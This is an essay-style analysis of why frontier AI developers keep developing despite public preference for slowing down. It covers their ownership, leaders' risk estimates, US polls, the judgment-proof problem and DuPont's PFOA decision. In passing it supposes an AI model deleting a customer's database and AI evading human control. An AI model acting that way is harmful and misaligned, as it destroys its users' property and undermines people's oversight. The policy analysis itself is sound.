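# Corporate momentum in risky technology: why companies keep doing what the public would prefer they did not

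## What is corporate momentum, and who builds frontier AI?

Corporate momentum is the tendency of a company to continue a hazardous activity because of commercial incentives and inertia, even when most of the public would prefer less of it. Cigarette makers kept selling for decades after doctors had linked smoking to lung cancer, and oil companies kept lead in petrol long after physicians first warned against it. There are similar cases in the chemical and nuclear industries. The newest example may be the frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their leaders have said for years that the technology could end in catastrophe, and in September 2026 several of them called for a slower pace. Development continues, although polls suggest that much of the public would also like it to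 slow down.

### Four conditions

The phrase names a pattern and explains nothing by itself. Complaints that companies put profit before people cover too much to be useful, so it helps to be strict about what counts. A case of corporate momentum meets four conditions:

1. The hazard falls partly on people who did not agree to it.
2. The company knows of the hazard, or should know of it on the evidence of the day.
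3. Most people would prefer less of the activity.
4. The activity continues.

The first condition rests on the economic idea of an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. Suppose a bar plays loud music until two in the morning. The owner makes money and the customers enjoy themselves, but the family upstairs loses sleep. The owner means the family no harm, but pays only for the speakers and the DJ, so the music runs later than it would if the owner also had to pay the family by the hour. Externalities can also be good, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door for free. Frontier AI has both kinds. A patient who has never used a chatbot may one day take a drug that AI helped to design, and may also have her medical records stolen by a thief who used AI.

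The definition includes "partly" because consent is usually a matter of degree. Smokers choose to buy cigarettes, though often after becoming addicted as teenagers, and their children never chose to be exposed to the smoke. The definition also includes "should know" so that a company cannot avoid the second condition by never commissioning a study.

The third condition is the hardest to check. Scientific polling began only in the 1930s, so nobody knows what share of motorists in 1925 wanted lead removed from their petrol. "Less" can also mean anything from a slower pace to a total ban, and many people want less of something they keep buying. The condition still rules out some technologies, such as commercial aviation. Aviation meets the other three conditions, since aircraft sometimes crash into bystanders on the ground, the manufacturers know this, and the flights continue, but there is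 little sign that most people want fewer flights.

A case can meet all four conditions without the company being in the wrong, because majorities can misjudge a hazard. Nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, yet at times most people in some countries have wanted the reactors closed.

### Incentive and inertia

The definition includes two forces, incentives and inertia, which look alike from outside. A company with an incentive continues an activity because it still benefits from it. Inertia means that past commitments, routines and beliefs keep the activity going by default, without anyone reassessing whether it is worthwhile. A rough test for an incentive is whether the company would enter the business today if it were not already in it.

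Which remedy is likely to work depends on whether the company is still weighing costs against benefits. A tax, a ban or larger damages would make the hazard less profitable, so they should work on a company that is. A company that has stopped weighing them may pay the same tax for years as a cost of business. It needs something that forces a decision, such as a licence that expires or a new chief executive with no attachment to the old product, and perhaps some help with the cost of getting out. Outside reviewers, however, are likely to produce a well-argued case for carrying on if the hazard is profitable for the company.

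Real cases mix inertia with current incentives. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to pay Google at least about $121.3 billion over the roughly seven years to July 2033, whether or not it uses the computing power it is paying for, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. That past commitment changes the company's incentives now. Unless Anthropic can find another buyer for the computing power, using it up to the minimum costs nothing extra. A director who weighed everything afresh would therefore have a stronger reason to continue than before the contract was signed. For contracts like this one, the best time to intervene has passed by the time the hazard becomes a public issue.

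### The developers and their owners

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead frontier AI in late 2026. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, also build large general models. So do several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and Zhipu.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion from the share sale, and another $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The public offering was the largest ever, and it went ahead despite what Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) called "public anxiety that the technology threatens lives and livelihoods".

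Anthropic's investors have little say over the company. Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. The seven co-founders hold a single special share through a company of their own. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on the profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, reportedly owned only about 2% of the company when it was preparing its IPO (The Next Web, *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*).

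Amazon and Google are shareholders without a vote, but they can still influence Anthropic through their other business with it. They rent it chips and sell its models through their cloud services, while offering the same customers their own rival models, Nova and Gemini. Cloud marketplaces of this kind brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% in the first nine months of 2026, Lichtenberg reported.

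Anthropic is not short of cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of selected parts of the filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) estimated that the company had raised $141 billion before the public sale and still had $131 billion of it. He also put its cash flow for the first half of the year at a positive $3.9 billion. On those figures, the company could survive a slower year. Its finances are tighter over the longer term, since its minimum payments to Google and Amazon alone come to about $231 billion over the next decade.

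OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit and set up a for-profit business in 2019. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls that business, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. Like Anthropic, the business is now a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance the owners' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The bigger change, described in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, is that investors' profits are no longer capped and all shareholders hold ordinary equity. Under the old structure, any profit beyond 100 times an investor's original stake would have gone to the non-profit. A cap that high would have mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale, so removing it raised investors' payoff in the same outcome in which its leaders' worst fears apply.

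OpenAI still raises money privately. In November 2026 it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, from investors including the Japanese group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. Investors had become slightly less eager by then. OpenAI had hoped for up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

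Google DeepMind is part of Google and has no outside shareholders of its own. Google's parent company, Alphabet, can pay for it out of advertising and cloud revenue. Google also has a stake in Anthropic, so it gains when that competitor does well. Meta pays for its models largely out of advertising revenue. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, a record until Anthropic broke it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

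### What their leaders have said about the danger

Leaders of these companies have been unusually frank about what might go wrong. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at between 5% and 50%. Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Musk, who had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in June 2025 that it was happening with or without him and that he would rather take part than watch.

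All four statements appear in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares want the work stopped, so they picked alarming lines, but Amodei has made much the same case himself. In a long essay of January 2026, he named biology as his greatest worry and saw a serious risk of an attack that could kill millions. He also listed AI companies among the dangers, since they control the data centres and the expertise and reach huge numbers of users every day. He thought the money would make restraint very hard, and wrote "This is the trap" in a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called his bleakest.

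Amodei was more specific about timing in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which predates the September call. He argued that the danger to computer security had already arrived with his own company's Claude Mythos Preview model. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI systems acting on their own might come not long after. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators test and can ground, but said nuclear material might soon be the better comparison.

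*Making Sense of the Death Race* includes a sceptical reading of such statements, in which some of the speakers may never have deeply believed what they said, and talk of doom in 2015 could bring a founder both funding and a reputation for vision. This may well be right about some of them, but it makes little difference to the second condition, because a company whose own chief executive publishes odds of catastrophe cannot claim to be unaware of the risk.

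Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the odds are guesses. They compare them with the standard for bridges, where engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. This is a fair criticism of anyone who quotes 10 to 25% calmly, though bridge engineers can draw on a long record of bridges and nobody has a record of superhuman AI. AI also differs from tobacco in this respect, because researchers could count dead smokers by the 1950s, while the largest hazards that AI leaders describe have not happened. A reasonable person can accept every quotation above and still think the true figure is tiny.

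A company can know about a hazard without having a plan for it. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers on their preparations for extreme risks. Anthropic got the highest grade, a D, as Grey and Segerie note in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

### Governability and five explanations

Governability is how far rules, owners, staff or public pressure can change a company's conduct when it would otherwise continue. A company that drops a dangerous product because customers have moved on to something better does not count as governed, since it would have stopped anyway. Ownership gives a first idea of where pressure could be applied. People who buy Anthropic's shares on the stock exchange cannot outvote its seven founders, so a campaign among ordinary shareholders would have to persuade the founders. At Google DeepMind, the people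 to persuade are the managers and directors of Alphabet, who have many other businesses to think about. At OpenAI, they are the board members of a foundation.

Why would a company need so much persuading? There are five main candidates for an answer, and they predict different things.

1. The hazard pays. The company keeps the profit while other people bear much of the harm. If so, companies should change course soon after somebody makes them pay for the harm, and seldom before.
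2. Rivals force the pace. Each company might like to slow down but expects the others to take its place. Such companies should welcome a limit that binds everyone and refuse to go first.
3. Past commitments carry the company on. Here the telling cases are companies that persist even when the activity has stopped making money.
4. Politics fails to stop it. Most people object, but they vote on other matters, or the industry gets to the rule-makers first.
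5. The public does not object as much as polls suggest. People tell a pollster that they want less, then go home and use the product.

The first four explanations can all hold at once. Grey and Segerie list competitive races and corporate indifference (accepting known risks for profit) among the factors that make every kind of AI risk worse. The combination matters for policy because a tax that would restrain a single polluter may, in a race, shift the market to whichever rival escapes it. The fifth explanation is an alternative to the other four. If it is right, frontier AI fails the third condition, and the apparent momentum is companies selling people something they want.

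## Does the public want AI development to slow down?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said the pace was too fast and 8% said it was too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Among Democrats, 76% said it was too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% thought the pace was about right.

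Several AI company leaders had called for a slower pace earlier that month, and news of the call might have raised the figure, though probably not by much. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found almost the same share in February, when 63% of 5,119 adults said AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% said too slowly. Pew's respondents could also say they were not sure, and 16% did. Only 19% called the pace about right, well below the AP-NORC figure, so some of the AP-NORC respondents who seemed content with the pace may have had no view.

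Other wordings give similar results. Six in ten voters told Fox News pollsters that the "use" of AI was moving too quickly (Bevan, *To AI or Not To AI?*, 2026). In a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, 71% thought AI development was too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). YouGov (2026) also found in February that 54% of Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI, while 4% thought they were investing too little.

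The polls differ on whether younger or older people worry more. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 worried more about the speed of AI development than people over 60. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours binding rules, concern about AI rises from 41% of those aged 18 to 34 to 73% of those 65 and over. The institute asked a different question, whether people were more excited or more concerned. It also used online volunteers, while AP-NORC recruits its panel at random, so the AP-NORC result deserves more trust where the two conflict.

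All of these respondents live in the United States. The hazards that AI leaders describe would also affect people in other countries, and an American majority does not show what people in India or China would prefer.

### The price of slowing down

Respondents can say that AI is moving too fast without weighing the downsides of slowing it, so some pollsters include a downside in the question. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a Fox News poll that asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, described a Gallup question in which keeping safety rules meant slower progress. In the Harris poll behind Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), the downside was delayed breakthroughs. The longest counter-argument appears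 in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), in a question about shared international safety standards. It included the opponents' warning that American progress would slow while China carried on "developing AI without restrictions".

| The cautious option | The price or objection | For caution | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop AI carefully | Less chance of staying ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% | Balara |
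| Keep rules on safety and data security | Capabilities develop more slowly | 80% | 9% | Vigers and Lall |
| Build AI slowly and get it right | Breakthroughs come later | 77% | 23% | Axios |
| Share safety standards with other countries | US progress slows while China continues | 55% | 26% | AI Policy Institute |

Respondents preferred caution by at least two to one in each poll, though the wording of some questions favored that answer. Harris described the faster option as one with mistakes along the way, which few people will say they want, and Gallup's faster option came with weaker safety rules.

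Support was lowest where the question spelled out the argument about China. The same question also included a warning that foreign governments might gain influence over American companies, so the argument about China may not explain the whole drop. Pollsters could isolate the effect of mentioning China by asking two random halves of a sample an otherwise identical question and mentioning China to only one half.

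Americans do care about the rivalry with China. In the same June survey, 71% ranked denying AI to America's enemies and keeping a strategic advantage above giving developers the freedom to innovate. But in the AP-NORC poll, fewer than half called competing with China extremely or very important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Mentioning China therefore probably shrinks the majority for caution without reversing it.

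Medical benefits might shrink support for a slowdown more. Americans expected AI to help medical advances but harm education, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A year later, they were divided over what AI would do for health care, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 77% who accepted later breakthroughs were giving up something abstract, and a parent might well answer differently if the question named a treatment for her child's illness.

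### A pause, a ban or safeguards

Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News report on a September 2026 poll. Most also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

Yet most people back a pause when pollsters propose one. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a summer 2025 survey of 1,509 adults, in which 67% favoured and 16% opposed a temporary pause on systems that "can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place". Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group that graded the developers, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until safety is proven. In August 2026, 72% told Just Capital, a research group that rates companies' conduct, that they supported pausing or slowing development to allow more careful evaluation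 of each new model (*People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast*, 2026).

The AI Policy Institute's June survey helps explain how people can back a pause but oppose a stop. It asked voters to choose between pairs of policies, including a ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe, which amounts to a pause. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for banning local data centres likewise fell from 57% to 38% once the alternative came with safeguards. Many people who back a pause seem to want the industry controlled, and will accept a pause if they are offered no other form of control.

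In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it, which is close to the ban that most respondents turned down. The question format explains some of this inconsistency, because some people will agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement. The safeguards option also promised a lot, describing guardrails that would prevent people from making bioweapons with AI and prevent AI from evading human control. Anyone who expects such guardrails to work has little reason to want a ban, but developers do not yet know how to guarantee them for much more capable systems. If voters came to doubt that any regulator could deliver the safeguards, their choice would look more like the one between a ban and nothing, which the ban won easily.

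On this evidence, most Americans favour a slower pace and would accept a temporary pause if it were the only restraint available. They also want testing before release. The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In March 2026, 74% of adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. A complete stop lacks majority support, and most voters would accept mandatory safeguards instead of a temporary ban.

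People agree much less on who should regulate AI. Voters polled by Fox News split almost evenly between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). But when the AI Policy Institute offered only two choices, 62% preferred government-led standards and 24% preferred company-led ones.

People also want a slowdown for different reasons. Just Capital asked supporters of a pause which concern they most wanted companies to address during it. The most common concern was data privacy and security at 21%, followed by AI safety, including loss of control, at 20%, accuracy and reliability at 16%, and job losses at 10%. Another 23% named no particular concern. The catastrophes that worry some AI company leaders are only part of what the public has in mind. A company might satisfy many of these respondents without slowing down if it protected people's data better and made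 fewer errors.

### How much voters care

AI has low salience, meaning that it has little influence on whom voters choose to support. In June 2026, only 1% of voters told Echelon Insights (2026) that AI was the biggest issue facing the country, and 4% ranked it first or second. The cost of living got 46%. Similarly, only 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to midterm voters.

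Such rankings probably understate concern about AI, because AI overlaps with other items on the list. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. If a pollster had asked him for the country's biggest issue, he might well have said "jobs and the economy", which 23% of Echelon's voters ranked first or second. AI may also become a bigger political issue. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected it to, though people are not always good at predicting what they will care about.

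Voters who already care about AI have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the rest divided almost equally between those who trusted Democrats, those who trusted Republicans and those who trusted both. A July survey by Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy. What people want on AI may never become law, because it decides so few votes.

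### Are users already getting what they want?

One objection to taking the polls at face value is that more than a billion people use AI products, most of them by choice. It relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that what people do with their time and money is better evidence of what they want than what they say. On this view, someone who complains about AI but asks ChatGPT for recipes wants AI.

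Pew Research Center found that about half of American adults used chatbots by February 2026, up from a third in 2024, and that about a quarter used them daily. Thirty per cent of adults said that chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% said that chatbots hurt it.

Using AI does not seem to mean being content with the pace of its development. In Just Capital's survey, people who used AI every day were the most interested in slowing down, with 78% supporting a pause or a slowdown and 49% supporting it strongly. This result needs some caution because the respondents were online volunteers. Daily users were also more likely than other people to call every listed downside of a pause a major problem, so some of them may just give strong answers to everything. Still, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which draws on a survey from summer 2026,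 also found little sign that use reassures people. Half of all Americans described themselves as worried about AI, as did 48% of daily users.

Public opinion of AI has also worsened while use has grown. Nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to a Bentley University and Gallup survey that Semafor reported.

People can use AI products and still want development to slow down, because buying a product is not consent to the risks that its maker imposes on everyone. If a customer cancels her chatbot subscription, the company will build the next chatbot just as fast, and she will bear the same risk without the benefit. She therefore has a reason to subscribe whether or not she wants a slower pace, so her subscription doesn't show which she wants. Similarly, a fisherman can favour a catch limit and still fish as usual until one is imposed.

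Consent would also have to come from the people who bear the risk, including the half of American adults who do not use chatbots. An engineered virus would endanger them too. Some AI use is also hardly a choice. Six in ten Americans read the AI summaries that search engines place at the top of results without users requesting them.

Slower development also wouldn't take away the products people already like. The ban the AI Policy Institute described applied only to building systems more powerful than existing ones. Someone can like today's ChatGPT without wanting its successor soon.

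The objection is partly right. Use on this scale is good evidence against the claim that the public rejects AI, and it fits the finding that most people do not want development to stop. It also points to a weakness in the polls, since respondents can support a slowdown without giving anything up. If a slowdown raised subscription prices or delayed a tool people were waiting for, support would probably fall, though it is hard to say how far.

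But the objection fails as an argument about pace, because customers have no way to buy slower development. Frontier AI therefore meets the third condition for corporate momentum, at least among Americans, if "less" means slower development under stricter control.

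## When does a dangerous activity pay for the company that runs it?

For a company that cares only about money, a hazardous activity is worthwhile if the profit is larger than what the company can expect to pay for the harm. Suppose a project would earn $2 billion but has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $500 billion of damage. If the company had to pay for all the damage, its expected bill would be 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, and it would drop the project. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. If it has $50 billion in assets, its expected bill is $0.5 billion, and the project is worth $1.5 billion to it.

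Society loses from the same project. Other people bear the remaining $450 billion of damage when the company runs out of money, so the expected harm is still $5 billion. If the profit is the only benefit, society's expected loss is $3 billion.

In general:

- The company gains if profit > chance of harm × what it would have to pay.
- Society gains if total benefit > chance of harm × full harm.

A company can end up paying far less than its assets are worth. Regulators may never find out about the harm, or victims may fail to prove who caused it. Payment may also come late, which makes it cheaper because the company can invest the money in the meantime. At a 7% annual return, about 26 cents set aside now covers a dollar due in twenty years. If the victims in the example had an even chance of winning in court and waited twenty years for their money, the expected cost to the company today would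 fall from $500 million to about $65 million.

Profit is rarely the only benefit, since customers usually value a product at more than they pay for it. If customers gained $4 billion from the project on top of the company's $2 billion, society would come out $1 billion ahead, and the project should go ahead despite the danger. Society would break even if customers gained $3 billion. The company would proceed whether they gained more or less than that, because it doesn't receive the value customers get beyond the price.

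The same gap can stop a project that society would want. If the project earned only $0.4 billion but customers gained $10 billion, the company would abandon it and society would miss out on $5.4 billion. A drug that AI helped to design might be worth far more to patients than to the AI developer, so nobody can tell from the profits alone whether a developer is doing too much or too little.

### The judgment-proof problem

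Victims cannot collect the missing $450 billion from the company's owners because limited liability means that owners can lose no more than they invested. A pensioner with $1,000 of shares can lose the $1,000, but not her house. The rule has a sensible purpose, since few people would buy shares in a company they could not supervise if its mistakes might ruin them.

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, and so is not fully deterred by having to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets and plans for a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The company may build a plant that it should not build, and may spend too little on making it safe.

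The $2 billion project illustrates the second effect. Suppose the company could halve the chance of an accident by spending $0.4 billion on safety. That would spare society $2.5 billion in expected harm, but it would reduce the company's own expected bill by only $0.25 billion, so the company would not spend the money.

Shavell found that this problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it was careless. If courts treated the $0.4 billion measure as the minimum acceptable care, the company would adopt it to avoid its entire $0.5 billion expected bill. But a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has little reason to consider whether the project should exist. Courts also have to know what adequate care is, which may be hard for frontier AI.

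A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 in assets who insures against $100,000 of liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would not otherwise have to pay. This is one argument for making insurance compulsory.

Frontier AI developers are much richer than Shavell's electricity company. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public, but much of that value reflects investors' hope of future profit, which would shrink just when victims sought compensation. Its cash is a better guide to what it could pay. It may have around $250 billion, counting Mowshowitz's estimate of its reserves and the proceeds of the share sales. That would cover almost any ordinary accident, but an engineered pandemic could cost trillions.

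### DuPont's choice in 1984

Few companies leave enough records for anyone to check these calculations against a real decision. DuPont, the American chemical company, is an exception. It used a chemical called PFOA to make the non-stick coating Teflon, and lawsuits later forced it to hand over thousands of internal documents. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used these documents to reconstruct a decision that DuPont executives made in May 1984.

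By then DuPont had evidence that PFOA could be harmful. Its chief toxicologist had found by the early 1960s that the chemical enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 a company doctor noted raised liver enzymes in workers' blood, and by the end of that decade DuPont knew that PFOA did not break down and that it built up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported birth defects in the young of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven exposed workers, and two had eye and nostril defects. It moved women out of the PFOA unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours.

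In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from homes and public fountains near the plant in West Virginia, and laboratory tests found PFOA in it. The heads of nine business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it and build an incinerator to cut emissions, or keep using it without one. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping, but the executives chose to continue without the incinerator, and production more than doubled.

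Shapira and Zingales estimated what each option was worth, in millions of 1984 dollars:

| Option | Profit | Cost of incinerator | Harm to health | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using PFOA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue with the incinerator | about 1,100 | 18.8 | little, if it worked | up to about 1,080 |
| Continue without it | about 1,100 | 0 | at least 369 | at most about 730 |

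The profit figure comes from DuPont's estimate that $100 million to $200 million a year was at stake. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The health figure is deliberately low. It covers only six diseases among 70,000 people near the plant and excludes environmental damage. On these numbers, making Teflon was still worthwhile, and DuPont's failure was not building the incinerator. Even if the incinerator had prevented only a tenth of the harm, it would have been worth about twice its cost.

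Not spending the $18.8 million may still have been the right choice for DuPont's shareholders. The company eventually paid more than $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and medical monitoring, but the largest settlement came 33 years after the 1984 meeting. Discounted to that year at the 1984 interest rate of 9.8%, the total is about $100 million. Spending $18.8 million to avoid that cost made financial sense only if the chance of having to pay it was above 19%.

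Shapira and Zingales doubt that the executives would have put the chance that high, because DuPont's exposure depended on a run of luck. Through a family connection, farmers whose cattle were dying found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. He obtained unguarded emails from the early days of handheld devices. A West Virginia court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. His team used settlement money to pay for a health study of about 65,000 people. Shapira and Zingales point out that four independent events, each with a 50% chance, all happen only about 6% of the time.

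This is the weakest step in the argument. The truth could have come out in other ways, so the odds of it coming out exactly as it did understate the chance of detection. Some of the lucky events also increased the penalty rather than the chance of detection. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered chemical companies a limited amnesty for late reports of risks. It received 11,000, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Companies had evidently withheld a lot of information without being caught, so a perceived chance of detection below 19% is plausible, though nobody can confirm it.

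There is also no record of the executives making such a calculation. The memo on the meeting mentions a consensus that PFOA was not a health hazard at low levels, and Shapira and Zingales accept that the uncertainty was real. Insiders did call PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", but Shapira and Zingales date the remark to the 1980s in one passage and the early 1990s in another, so it may not reflect what anyone expected in 1984. The numbers show that the choice probably paid, but a company acting out of habit could have made the same choice.

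The executives also chose to stay uncertain. In 1991, when DuPont scientists asked for money to study PFOA's effects, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". A company lawyer held workshops on what not to write down. This silence helped the company because, by law, the EPA could restrict an existing chemical only with evidence of a substantial risk, and companies held most of the evidence. Silence also protected individuals. By the time the press took a serious interest in 2003, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired.

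DuPont stopped using PFOA in 2013, shortly after an independent panel linked it to six diseases. This fits the prediction that a company seldom changes its practices until someone can make it pay for the harm.

Frontier AI developers have similar control over information about harm. Only they have full records of what users ask and how the models fail, and Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that developers have financial reasons to play down what they find. Only 4% of the company papers they examined, from 2020 to early 2025, dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance and persuasion. The share among university papers was just 6%, so commercial incentives are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The comparison with DuPont is also imperfect because AI leaders discuss the hazards of their technology in public, whereas DuPont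 hid its hazard.

### Fines and share prices

Some companies profit from breaking the law even when regulators catch them. *Profiting from Pollution* covers the civil cases that the EPA brought under the Clean Air Act against fixed sites such as power plants and refineries. In 36% of them, the company profited even after paying the fine, and almost every large violation was profitable. For years, the copper producer Asarco put off spending about $150 million on pollution controls at an Arizona smelter. In 2015 it agreed to pay a $4.5 million penalty and spend $9 million on local projects, which still left it about $32.5 million better off.

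Breaking the law remained profitable after fines in 36% of cases, and the EPA could legally have imposed a larger penalty in every one of them. Total fines would have had to be four or five times higher to remove the gains. Fines did remove the gain in the other 64% of cases, but a company deciding whether to break the law would also consider the chance of never facing a case.

Customers and investors seem to add little to the legal penalties a company faces for environmental violations. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies' market value fell on news of a violation by about as much as the legal penalties. This suggests investors did not expect many customers or staff to leave. The study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 but had the fines for only 148, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. Brady,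 Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result and found no significant reputational penalty in newer data either.

Investors react more strongly to explosions. *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* covers 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries from 1990 to 2005, after which the companies lost an average of 1.3% of their market value within two days. Each casualty was associated with a loss of $164 million, and a toxic release with a loss of $1 billion. Courts rarely award as much as $164 million for one death, so investors were probably also considering factors such as damaged equipment, tighter regulation or the discovery that the company ran its plants badly.

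Shapira and Zingales think reputation deters companies from causing harm when the harm is immediate, concentrated and certain. Some AI failures are like this. If a model deletes a customer's database, the customer knows whom to blame and can switch to a competitor. But the victims of an engineered virus might not be customers, and might never learn which company's model helped make it.

### Would the shareholders agree?

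Hart and Zingales (2017) argue in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that a company which pollutes for profit may not be doing what its shareholders want. Most shareholders are ordinary people who own shares directly or through their pension funds, and some of them pay extra for an electric car or fair trade coffee. They may not want a company to do on their behalf what they would refuse to do themselves.

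Hart and Zingales were answering the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1970 that executives should generally make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. He thought owners who care about good causes could support them with their own money. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, since a shareholder can donate as easily as the company can. They reject it when profit and harm come from the same act and nobody can cheaply undo the harm. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders who spent their dividends on gun control might achieve less than Walmart could have by not selling the magazines.

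In their model, each shareholder gives harm to other people some weight between zero and one. She votes for the clean option if the harm it prevents, multiplied by that weight, exceeds the lost profit. DuPont's incinerator would have cost $18.8 million and prevented up to $369 million of harm. A shareholder who valued a dollar of harm to strangers at just over five cents of her own money would have voted to build it, even with no risk of a penalty. But the shareholders didn't know about the choice, and Shapira and Zingales found no sign in the documents that even the directors had taken an active part in it.

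Takeovers can push a company away from what its shareholders would vote for. Suppose shares in a clean company are worth $100, and would be worth $110 if it switched to a dirty method. A bidder can offer $105 and make the switch. A shareholder who would vote against pollution may still sell, because her few shares are unlikely to decide the outcome and she does not feel responsible for it. Takeovers to clean up a dirty company are rare, because the bidder would have to pay about $110 for shares that would be worth $100 after the clean-up.

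According to an article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Hart and Zingales expect this drift towards amoral conduct if shareholders judge actions only by their consequences and nothing prevents hostile takeovers. Shareholders who followed Kant's rule of acting only as they would want everyone to act might refuse to sell their shares to a hostile bidder.

Another ProMarket article defends Friedman against the proposal, arguing that outsiders can easily check whether managers are maximising a company's value. A manager told to maximise "welfare" could spend the company's money on a favourite cause and justify this as ethical. Hart and Zingales would let shareholders vote on such questions, and Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* points out that shareholders who care only about profit would then vote against the cause. This seems a good answer to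 the worry about managers, but it does less for the victims, since the people who drink the water get no say unless they own shares. Mejia (2021), a professor at Fordham University, argues that the proposal falls short ethically.

The drift is also a prediction from a model, and a count of clean companies that turned dirty after a takeover would make it more convincing. The premise that owners care about more than money has some support. In a later paper, Hart and Zingales note that some shareholders press companies to take steps that may reduce their market value.

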